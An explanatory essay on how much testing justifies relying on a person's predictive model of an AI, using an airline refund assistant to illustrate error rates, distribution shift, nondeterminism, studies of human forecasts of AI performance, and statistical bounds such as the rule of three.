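# How much testing justifies extrapolating a person's predictive model of an AI

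## What is a person's predictive model of an AI, and what does extrapolating it mean?

A person's predictive model of an AI is the rule they use to predict what the AI will do on a given input. The rule may be explicit, like a written policy that a company expects its chatbot to follow, or unspoken, like a regular user's sense of which requests the chatbot handles well. Extrapolating the model means relying on it for inputs on which nobody has yet checked its predictions against the AI's behaviour.

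Relying on an AI in practice usually involves some extrapolation. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) treats trust in an AI as resting on the user's ability to forecast what it will do on future inputs. Tests provide only part of the basis for such forecasts. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) notes that behavioural evaluations cover a small fraction of the settings in which people may use a language model (a program that generates text piece by piece).

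Research on how people work with machines uses the term "mental model". *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the user's understanding of a system's strengths, weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. A predictive model is narrower, in that it makes checkable predictions about particular cases.

### The rule, the miss and the error rate

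Mathematically, the AI is a function f that maps an input x to a behaviour f(x), and the person's predictive model is a function h that maps x to a predicted behaviour h(x). A miss is an input x where h(x) differs from f(x).

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses h this way, for the expectations a reader forms from an AI's explanation of one answer. In the paper's example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to get there too. GPT-4 answered that it was not, so the reader's h was wrong.

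Their h can also return "cannot tell", and they leave those cases out of the score. Someone can then get a perfect score by abstaining whenever a case looks difficult, so Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made their participants predict the model's output for every input.

The error rate is the share of cases, drawn from a stated distribution, on which h misses. If D is the input distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs, then

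err_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

The subscript is easy to drop but should stay, because a rule has an error rate only on a particular mix of inputs. The same rule can do well on one mix and badly on another.

Suppose an airline runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model. An analyst reads some transcripts and concludes that the assistant grants a refund exactly when the ticket is refundable. Here x is a customer's conversation and the booking behind it, h(x) is the analyst's prediction, "refund" or "no refund" according to the ticket, and f(x) is what the assistant does. The airline then runs 3,000 test conversations picked at random from past enquiries, and the analyst's prediction is correct every time.

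Real tests closely resemble this example. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, where an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow a written policy on changes, cancellations and refunds. It scores the agent by comparing the booking database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a corrected set of these airline tasks and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

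### Predicting behaviour and judging it

A miss is a mismatch between a person's rule and an AI's behaviour, and the behaviour itself may be good. Suppose the airline cancels a flight and the assistant correctly refunds a passenger whose ticket was non-refundable. The analyst predicted a refusal, so this is a miss. Now suppose the assistant wrongly refuses refunds to every customer who paid with a voucher, and the analyst has added this pattern to the rule. These refusals are not misses, even though the customers were treated wrongly, because the analyst's rule predicts them.

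*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the extreme case of an AI that always produces the worst possible result, which is perfectly predictable because the forecast "it will fail" is always right. The paper also describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 percent. One does worse as roads get more winding, and a simple formula using only winding predicts its performance quite well. For two others, no simple formula using winding and fog captures the pattern of failures, if there is one. A passenger can plan around a car that fails on winding roads. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that two agents can have equal accuracy even though one always fails on the same known tasks and the other fails without a pattern.

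Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make AI models understandable to people, have a measure of this called simulatability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, required that a person be able to take in the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation from input to output, which no one can do with a large neural network. The term is now used in a sense that concerns only outputs. Hase and Bansal, following a 2017 review by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and simulatability is the accuracy of those predictions.

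Experimenters mostly use the measure to find out whether an explanation helps. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for instance, the predictor makes predictions first without the explanation and then with it, and the difference between the two scores is the explanation's effect. *Forward simulation* asks people to predict the model's output for a new input. *Counterfactual simulation* shows them an input and its output, then asks them to predict the output for an altered version of that input.

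Such experiments have to separate predicting the AI's answer from working out the right one, because an observer who only does the second will still agree with any AI that is usually right. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to predict a "robot's" answer and not to state their own belief. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that knowing the right answer would not be enough to predict the model's.

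Even on balanced cases, an observer can score well without seeing any of the tested model's outputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models in place of human observers and gave them only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. Always giving the correct answer should score 0.5 on balanced cases. The observers scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they shared at least 40 percent of the tested model's mistakes on those datasets.

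The refund analyst may be in a similar position. If the airline's fare rules already say that refundable tickets qualify for refunds, anyone who had read them could have made the same 3,000 correct predictions without knowing anything about this assistant in particular. This doesn't affect an estimate of how often the rule misses on similar conversations, since that estimate depends only on how many predictions were correct. It is a weakness where the assistant departs from the fare rules, because the record contains no such case to learn from.

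### What the prediction is about

The more of the behaviour h describes, the harder it is to get right. The exact output is the hardest thing to predict. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a model choosing among 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step has about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of twenty tokens. Nobody predicts the refund assistant's exact wording, and the airline doesn't need anyone to.

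It is usually enough to predict a property of the output, such as whether the assistant refuses, whether its answer is right, or whether the customer gets a refund. The property needs a definition precise enough to decide every case. For example, the airline policy in τ-bench, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints, lets the agent offer certain customers a certificate worth $100 per passenger when they complain about a cancelled flight. If the analyst waits until after seeing the transcript to decide whether the certificate counts as a refund, they can avoid counting a failed prediction against almost any rule.

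A person can also predict a frequency. In one evaluation that Blandfort and Pawar use, forecasters predict, for each exam subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar check whether the forecasts rank the subjects correctly and how far they are from the measured rates. A forecaster can rank the subjects well while predicting rates that are far too low for all of them.

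Finally, a person may predict that the assistant *never* does something, such as refund a non-refundable ticket. This is a yes-or-no prediction about all conversations at once, so a single exception makes it false.

### When the same input gives different behaviour

Most language models can behave differently on the same input, whereas f has so far returned one behaviour for each input. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is drawn at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message in several runs. It may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. A different token early on can change which tool the agent uses, and therefore what it learns and does next.

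Operators can set a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. In theory this removes the randomness, but commercial interfaces to language models still give varying results, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero wherever the model supported it, and found that success or failure on the same task still varied considerably between runs for all 15 models. They attribute the remaining variation to factors such as arithmetic rounding and server load.

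A prediction for one input therefore becomes a probability. Let p(x) be the chance that the assistant grants a refund in conversation x. If p(x) is 0.7, the flat prediction "refund" is wrong in 30 percent of runs, and no other flat prediction does better. Even the correct forecast, 70 percent, is penalized under the usual scoring rules. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. This is the lowest average score any forecast can get for this input, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates such a minimum with a biased coin. Misses can thus come from a poor rule or from chance in the AI, and rerunning the same input is the direct way to tell which. Levy and colleagues forecast this repeatability itself, defined as the probability that another run gives the same final answer.

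The chance also differs greatly from input to input. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61 percent of the tasks in a simulated shop on a single try, but only about 25 percent on all of eight tries. If every task had the same 61 percent chance of success, the model would have completed only about 2 percent of them on all eight tries. It must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and inconsistently or almost never on others, and the average doesn't show which are which.

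For an AI of this kind, the error rate is an average over runs as well as inputs. The 3,000 refund conversations are fair evidence about that average, but because each was run only once, they are weak evidence that any one of them would end the same way if run again.

The input, too, includes more than the customer's message. It includes anything the assistant can draw on, such as the booking record, the policy text, the earlier conversation and the current time. The τ-bench policy lets a customer cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, so the same request about the same ticket can require opposite actions an hour apart.

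### Three claims about the refund rule

The conclusions the analyst may draw from 3,000 matches depend on where the conversations came from. Suppose the airline took them from the enquiries of one quiet March, all in English, and ran them on the assistant's current version with a copy of the booking database. The tested region is the kinds of input this sampling could have produced, together with the conditions of the tests. It is much larger than the 3,000 conversations, since the March enquiries could have yielded many others. The untested region includes conversations in Portuguese, any conversation after the airline replaces the underlying language model, and kinds of enquiry so rare in March that a sample of 3,000 would almost never contain one.

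The most modest claim is that the rule has a low error rate on cases like those tested. Formally, err_D(h) is small, where D is the distribution that the tests sampled. For the refund rule, we can use statistics to calculate how often it could still be wrong in further March conversations, given that it has not been wrong yet. This requires random sampling and unchanged conditions, but no theory of how the assistant works.

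A bolder analyst claims that the rule also has a low error rate on a different distribution, D′, such as conversations from a week when a storm grounds half the fleet. The change from D to D′ is called a distribution shift. The τ-bench policy allows cancellation of any reservation if the airline cancelled the flight. Suppose the analyst's airline has the same exception, but no such case came up in March. Two rules then fit all 3,000 conversations equally well: "refund if the ticket is refundable" and "refund if the ticket is refundable or the airline cancelled the flight". The rules give different predictions for a large part of the storm week's queue, and more March conversations without airline cancellations would not help the analyst choose between them.

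Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give a medical example. Two different internal models of a disease fit everything an observer has seen of an AI that chooses treatments, yet they would lead the AI to choose opposite treatments once patients take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The observer has no reason to prefer one model over the other. It is a separate question whether tests chosen to exercise more of the AI's parts, as software engineers' coverage criteria require, would provide one.

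Shifts also vary in size. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes predicting a new case of a familiar kind from predicting responses to classes of instruction, or whole domains, that the predictor has never seen. A customer asking for a refund in an unusual way is a smaller shift from March than a customer asking about a hotel booking.

The strongest claim is global predictability: h(x) = f(x) for every x in a stated domain, and on every run if the assistant samples its answers. This claim doesn't depend on an input distribution, so even an error rate of one in a billion, which would satisfy most airlines, makes it false. For the refund rule, the claim is false if there is any conversation, including one a fraudster composes for the purpose, in which the assistant refunds a non-refundable ticket or refuses to refund a refundable one. The domain needs to be stated as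 carefully as the rule, because "every conversation" could mean every conversation in English with the current version and a working database, or it could mean anything a customer can type. There are 10^93 possible twenty-token messages from a customer, just as there are 10^93 possible twenty-token replies.

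## How well do people predict an AI beyond the cases they have seen?

People usually form a predictive model from far fewer than 3,000 cases. Someone who has asked a chatbot a few dozen questions already expects it to handle some new questions well and fail at others. Experimenters study these expectations by showing participants some of an AI's right and wrong answers, then asking them to predict how it will do on questions they have not seen it answer. Most of the experiments concern capability, or whether the AI will get something right, and few concern other behaviour, such as whether an assistant will grant a refund.

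### From one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, introduced the term *human generalization function* for the way people's beliefs about a model change when they see it answer a question. A person starts with a belief b(x | f), the probability that model f will answer question x correctly. After seeing f's answer to a different question, x′, the person revises this probability to b(x | x′, f), which is the output of the generalization function. The difference between the two probabilities measures how much the person thinks x′ reveals about x.

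Vafa and colleagues measured these beliefs in an online survey. They took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that were difficult for language models at the time. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and gave a new estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples.

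For most pairs of questions picked at random, respondents didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they showed more of those pairs in the next stage. On 492 new pairs, BERT ranked a pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't about 81 percent of the time. A baseline that used only whether the AI's first answer was right did so 60 percent of the time. People's generalisations are therefore fairly regular. Wrong answers also seem to change beliefs more often than right ones, since BERT's average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

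A stronger model can do worse in practice than a weaker one if people generalise wrongly about it. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who concludes that it is good at all mathematics will give it single-variable problems and get wrong answers. A model that can do only arithmetic is less capable, but its user may recognise this and give it only arithmetic problems.

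To look for this effect in real models, they compared BERT's estimates of human beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models. All eight are now old, and the strongest was GPT-4. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the estimated belief, each case scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

and the researchers rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α makes wrong answers count for more. It corresponds to a cautious user, who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). For a user with a 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. For a user with a 99 percent threshold it had the worst, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

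The reversal is small and relies on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable. The low scores are more informative. At the 99 percent threshold, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so a score near 0.38 means people would have given the model roughly a 60 percent chance of correctly answering questions it went on to fail. This was true of all eight models.

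Some of the failures were on questions very close to ones the model had got right. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out a soccer player's position after a series of swaps. Respondents who saw this became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes such errors as local and opaque, and argues that they can make a model hard to use productively even when it is very good on average.

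### Why a mistake on an easy question counts for so much

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a mechanism for some of these errors. When people judge another person's mathematics, they assume that the person has an overall level of ability and that problems range from easy to hard. Almost anyone competent can solve the easy problems, so failing one is strong evidence of low ability, while failing a hard one is only weak evidence. Solving a hard problem is also better evidence of high ability than solving an easy one. People then use their new estimate of ability to revise their forecasts for every other problem, including much easier or harder ones.

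This works well for people, and the statistical models behind standardized school tests make similar assumptions. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI and use human difficulty in place of the AI's own. They call this human projection. In their model,

perceived difficulty = λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly a person projects. The forecasts go wrong to the extent that the AI's failures don't follow the human order.

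A small example shows how much depends on the assumed order. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong model would get 95 percent of easy questions and 70 percent of hard ones right, and a weak model 60 percent and 20 percent. The model then gets an easy question wrong. A strong model does this 5 percent of the time and a weak one 40 percent, so the probability that the model is strong falls from 1/2 to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40) = 1/9. The forecast for a hard question falls from 45 percent to

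1/9 × 0.70 + 8/9 × 0.20 ≈ 26 percent.

A second observer thinks that how hard humans find a question doesn't affect how this model performs. This observer expects a strong model to get 70 percent of all questions right and a weak one 20 percent. The same wrong answer lowers the observer's probability that the model is strong only to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.80) = 3/11, and the observer gives the model a 34 percent chance of getting a hard question right.

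| What both observers saw | First observer, next easy question | First observer, next hard question | Second observer, any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 78% | 45% | 45% |
| An easy question wrong | 64% | 26% | 34% |
| A hard question wrong | 70% | 34% | 34% |
| A hard question right | 87% | 59% | 59% |

Both observers apply probability theory correctly to the same answer, a mistake on an easy question. The first would still give the model easy questions but not hard ones, while the second sees no reason to treat easy and hard questions differently. To find out which of them has the better picture of the model, they would need to see many of its answers to both kinds of question.

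Dreyfuss and Raux collected answers of this kind by giving 414 questions from an international school mathematics test to people online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. The people got 67 percent right on average, and ChatGPT got 82 percent. ChatGPT did about as well on the questions people found hard as on those they found easy, so the second observer's assumption would have fit it better.

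The 911 participants who forecast ChatGPT's results reasoned more like the first observer. Their average forecast of 80 percent was almost exactly right, but their forecasts were too high for the easiest questions, at about 90 percent, and too low for the hardest, at 65 percent. For each additional percentage point of people who got a question wrong, their forecast fell by about 0.32 points. Among participants who forecast the results of a randomly chosen person, it fell by about twice as much, 0.65 points.

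Participants then saw one more of ChatGPT's answers and revised a forecast. A correct answer raised the forecast more if the question was hard for people, by an estimated 0.16 points for each point of difficulty. A wrong answer lowered it more if the question was easy for people, but the effect of difficulty was about half as large.

### Predicting an AI and deciding to use it

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a website for parents. Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one a parent asked. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install a seat and advice on baby food are both useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. The researchers found pairs of real answers that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed the more reasonable answers to 451 current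 or expecting parents and the less reasonable ones to 454.

The unreasonable mistakes lowered parents' beliefs about Dewey's performance by 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did. They also made parents less willing to use it. When offered a link to either Dewey or some parenting articles, 39 percent of parents who saw unreasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49 percent of those who saw reasonable ones. Later, 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second used Dewey, but these are only about 6 and 15 people.

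A preregistered experiment with 577 participants did not find the same effect on use (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger diagrams with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

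Seeing more errors led participants to bid less, an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate is precise enough to make a gap of five cents, the size the researchers had judged meaningful, unlikely, but a smaller effect could still exist.

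Participants may still have considered difficulty when predicting, because a bid measures reliance, which depends on more than the forecast. Someone who cares only about average winnings and thinks the tool has a 90 percent chance of success should bid 45 cents. Participants who had just watched it succeed on nine diagrams out of ten bid 27 cents. They may have expected the new diagrams to be harder, disliked the risk of losing money, or doubted their ability to write the instructions, which they had to do themselves in this phase. On a questionnaire, participants who had seen easy mistakes differed significantly from those who had seen hard ones in how useful they expected AI to be.

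The pattern of failures was also unusually easy to learn, since all the failures were at one end of the range. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI that is unlike a human if they can see clearly where it fails. Their example is the calculator, which is far better than people at arithmetic and useless at conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation.

How much people rely on an AI also depends on their confidence in themselves. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied 240 participants and found that, among people with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, those with more confidence in themselves handed over fewer tasks. For example, someone who expects an AI to get 70 percent of a set of questions right might use it if they expect to get 50 percent right alone, but ignore it if they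 expect to get 90 percent.

People who get better at predicting an AI's accuracy may not rely on it any differently. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), extra information improved some of the participants' beliefs about how accurate an AI's recommendations were, but the participants who received it moved their estimates toward those recommendations about as far as those who did not. An experiment that measured only this movement would have missed the improvement in beliefs.

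### Do practice and feedback help?

People can learn to predict an AI quite quickly if they find out after each prediction whether they were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) simulated an AI that was correct half the time and reported a confidence score with each answer. Their 200 participants predicted whether each answer was right from this score alone. The AI was systematically overconfident for one group, underconfident for another, and gave ordinary scores to a third. In these three groups, participants' accuracy rose from 55–62 percent in the first ten trials to 86–88 percent in the last ten.

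The fourth group had an AI that was more often right when it reported *low* confidence. The participants' accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent, but 44 percent of them still did little better than chance late in the experiment, compared with less than 15 percent in the other groups. The reversed scores were just as informative, so a perfect learner would have done equally well with them. These participants seem to have had trouble giving up the natural assumption that a confident AI is more likely to be right.

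Li and Steyvers drew every trial from the same distribution, so their results show that people can lower their error rate within a tested region. Biswas and colleagues studied the effect of changing the task. Their participants used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with the tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on trips and 90 percent on pictures. Participants completed ten trials per task and saw the correct answer after each one.

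Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under probability theory, given their starting beliefs. They also carried beliefs over to the next task, although accuracy in this experiment did not carry over between tasks. A participant who ended one task with a belief ten points higher than another's started the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, because a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task. This is a strict standard, since a newcomer to an assistant can't know that its skill at grammar is unrelated to its skill at planning trips.

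Dreyfuss and Raux found that some errors persist even after a good deal of feedback. Their participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics question to an AI or to a person. After each decision, they learned whether their choice had succeeded. People did better on the easy questions (78 percent correct, against 66 for the AI) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66 percent against 23), so the best policy was to give easy questions to a person and hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a person, 55 percent of participants settled on this policy and 34 percent gave every question to the AI. When the researchers described the AI as a black box, the figures were 73 and 15 percent. Making an AI seem human may encourage people to assume that questions that are hard for humans are also hard for the AI.

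Outside the laboratory, people often don't find out whether an answer was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss difficult reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the correct answer or always argued for the wrong one. With feedback after each conversation, participants followed the reliable chatbot 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without feedback, they followed the reliable chatbot 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent. These figures again measure reliance, but participants who could forecast the chatbots' accuracy well would probably not have followed them in this way. More conversations of the same kind would probably not have helped, because nothing in them showed which chatbot was wrong.

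### Do people know how well they predict?

People who know they predict an AI badly can test it more or rely on it less. In the few experiments that compare confidence with accuracy, people were often unaware of their errors. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students played a video game in which they landed a spacecraft between two flags. They then watched the first part of recorded landings, some by a person and some by a small neural network, and predicted whether each would succeed. The network often touched down outside the flags and then slid along the ground to get between them, which people seldom did.

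When the students knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 70 percent of the person's successful landings and 66 percent of the failures. For the network, the figures were 62 and 54 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The gap was similar when the students did not know who was flying, so it came from the network's unfamiliar way of flying and not from the label "AI". Afterwards, the students estimated that they had got about as many predictions right for the network as for the person. The network was simple by today's standards, but the students' mistake doesn't depend on how advanced it was. They had practised the game for 30 rounds and apparently assumed that this would help them predict both pilots equally well.

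Confidence can also rise without much improvement in accuracy. When Hong and Roth showed their 28 participants GPT-4's explanations of its answers, the participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61 to 63 percent.

### Predicting behaviour other than right answers

Hong and Roth's participants predicted what the model would answer, right or wrong. The other experiments tested predictions of whether an AI would succeed at something, and their results may not carry over to a rule like the refund analyst's. There is no obvious human scale of difficulty for granting a refund, so it isn't clear what an observer would project onto the AI. The analyst can also check predictions more easily, because the booking record shows whether the assistant granted the refund and the analyst doesn't need to know whether it should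 have. A user who predicts that an answer will be correct has to find the correct answer to check.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). The researchers compared these predictions with scores calculated from the model's internal activity as it processed the instructions. The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. People expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated.

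Participants were better at relative judgements. For every trait, people who predicted more of it tended to have written instructions that scored higher on it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. The errors were therefore mainly about how strong a trait would be. Some of them may come from the measurement itself, since the researchers had to convert ratings from 0 to 10 onto the scale of the scores. Participants made their predictions before their first conversation with the chatbot, so they had only their own instructions to extrapolate from. Because Karny and colleagues used the internal scores as the standard, their results don't show how well people predicted what the chatbots went on to write.

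## How many correct predictions limit the error rate on similar cases?

People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they predict an AI, so it helps to count their correct predictions. The refund analyst got 3,000 out of 3,000 right. That record limits how high the error rate is likely to be, but it can't show that the rate is zero. A rule that misses one conversation in 10,000 would still get through 3,000 without a miss about three times in four.

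### A rule fixed before the tests

Suppose the analyst wrote down the refund rule before seeing any of the test conversations, and the rule's true error rate is ε. The rule is right about one randomly chosen conversation with probability 1 − ε, and right about all n independently chosen conversations with probability (1 − ε)^n. For 3,000 conversations, the probability of no errors is less than one in a trillion if the error rate is 1 percent, and about 5 percent if it is 0.1 percent.

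The general limit follows because (1 − ε)^n is never larger than e^(−εn). Setting e^(−εn) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = ln(1/δ)/n.

If the true error rate is higher than ln(1/δ)/n, the chance of predicting all n test cases correctly is less than δ. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) proves this bound for any rule and any distribution of cases. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

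For the refund rule, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. The test results are therefore consistent with about 1,000 misses in a million similar airline conversations. The real number may be much smaller, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that.

Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for reports of operations with a complication rate of zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, repeat Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 example of two contrast agents for X-rays. The established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the new agent's rate of serious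 reactions, twelve times the old agent's rate. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78 percent chance of seeing no serious reactions in the new agent's first 167 patients.

The table shows how many tests without a miss the analyst would need to rule out various error rates.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
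| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes about one and a half times as many tests, but showing that the error rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many.

A few misses raise the limit but leave it useful. Under the exact binomial distribution, the 95 percent limit is about 0.16 percent with one miss in 3,000 and about 0.21 percent with two. Langford warns against the common shortcut of taking the average plus or minus two standard deviations, because for a perfect record it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the tests had proved that the rule never misses.

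"95 percent confidence" means that among rules with an error rate above 3/n, at most 5 percent would get through n tests without a miss. The chance that the refund rule's error rate is below that limit may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how plausible high and low error rates were before the tests.

### A rule adjusted to fit the tests

The limit of 0.1 percent holds only if the analyst settled on the rule without knowing the test results. An analyst who looks through the 3,000 conversations and adds exceptions until the rule fits them all also gets a perfect record, but that record is much weaker evidence. Similarly, if 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, even though none of them can predict coin tosses.

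To correct for this, we need to know how many rules the analyst could have ended up with. Let H be the set of candidate rules and |H| their number. A candidate with an error rate above ε has at most an e^(−εn) chance of a perfect record. The chance that at least one such candidate gets a perfect record is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

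ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n.

*Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) gives the full proof. With a single candidate, ln|H| is zero, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose the analyst considers 100 possible conditions, such as payment by voucher or a group booking, and can put each one into the rule or leave it out. There are then 2^100 candidate rules, and the limit is

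(100 ln 2 + ln 20)/3,000 ≈ 2.4 percent.

This allows about 24,000 misses in a million conversations, compared with 1,000 for the rule fixed in advance.

The increase is small even though 2^100 is about 10^30, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets this logarithm as the length of the description needed to identify the candidate the person chose. Here the description takes 100 yes-or-no answers, and each one adds about 0.023 percentage points to the limit. Fitting many cases is therefore good evidence for a short rule, but a rule with as many free choices as there are test cases could fit almost anything. With 3,000 yes-or-no choices, the limit for the refund rule would be 69 percent, higher than the 50 percent error rate expected from tossing a coin.

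The formula gives a worst case, so a rule fitted afterwards may be as good as one fixed in advance. The formula also requires a list of candidate rules, including those the analyst never tried but would have adopted if the data had been different. Nobody can write such a list for a regular user's unspoken sense of what a chatbot will do, so the correction can't be calculated.

Testing the rule on new conversations solves both problems. If the analyst freezes the fitted rule and it then predicts all of 3,000 new conversations correctly, the limit is again 0.1 percent, however the analyst arrived at the rule. If only 3,000 conversations are available, the analyst can write the rule using 1,000 and test it on the other 2,000. If it predicts all 2,000 correctly, the limit is 0.15 percent, much lower than the 2.4 percent from using all 3,000 to both write and test the rule.

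If the rule misses one of the new tests and the analyst adds an exception to cover it, those tests are no longer fresh, because they have become part of the data that shaped the rule. Choosing among a few frozen rules raises the limit on the error rate much less than revising a rule to fit the tests. If ten analysts each freeze a rule and the airline keeps one that made no misses in 3,000 tests, |H| is 10 and the limit is about 0.18 percent.

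### How likely is the perfect record to continue?

The airline may be less interested in a limit on the error rate than in the chance that the next few thousand conversations will also go as predicted. Calculating this requires a prior, which is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the error rate before the tests. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n correct predictions and no misses, Bayes' theorem turns it into a distribution with density (n + 1)(1 − ε)^n. Averaging (1 − ε)^m over this distribution gives the chance that the next m predictions will all be correct:

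(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 3,000 correct predictions with no errors, the next one has a 3,001 in 3,002 chance of being correct. The chance that the next 3,000 are all correct is only about 50 percent, and other perfect records likewise give about even odds of another of the same length. After the same 3,000 predictions, the chance of no errors is 9 percent over the next 30,000 and 0.3 percent over the next million.

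A single miss lowers these odds considerably. If the rule had been right 2,999 times and wrong once, the chance of getting the next 3,000 right would be about 25 percent. An analyst who repairs the rule after a miss can either restart the count from zero or keep the whole record, including the miss, and assume that the repair made no difference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the record is more conservative. If the miss came on the 3,000th test, the analyst would need 3,000 further successes after restarting the count, or about 4,200 if keeping the record, to have even odds of getting the next 3,000 cases right.

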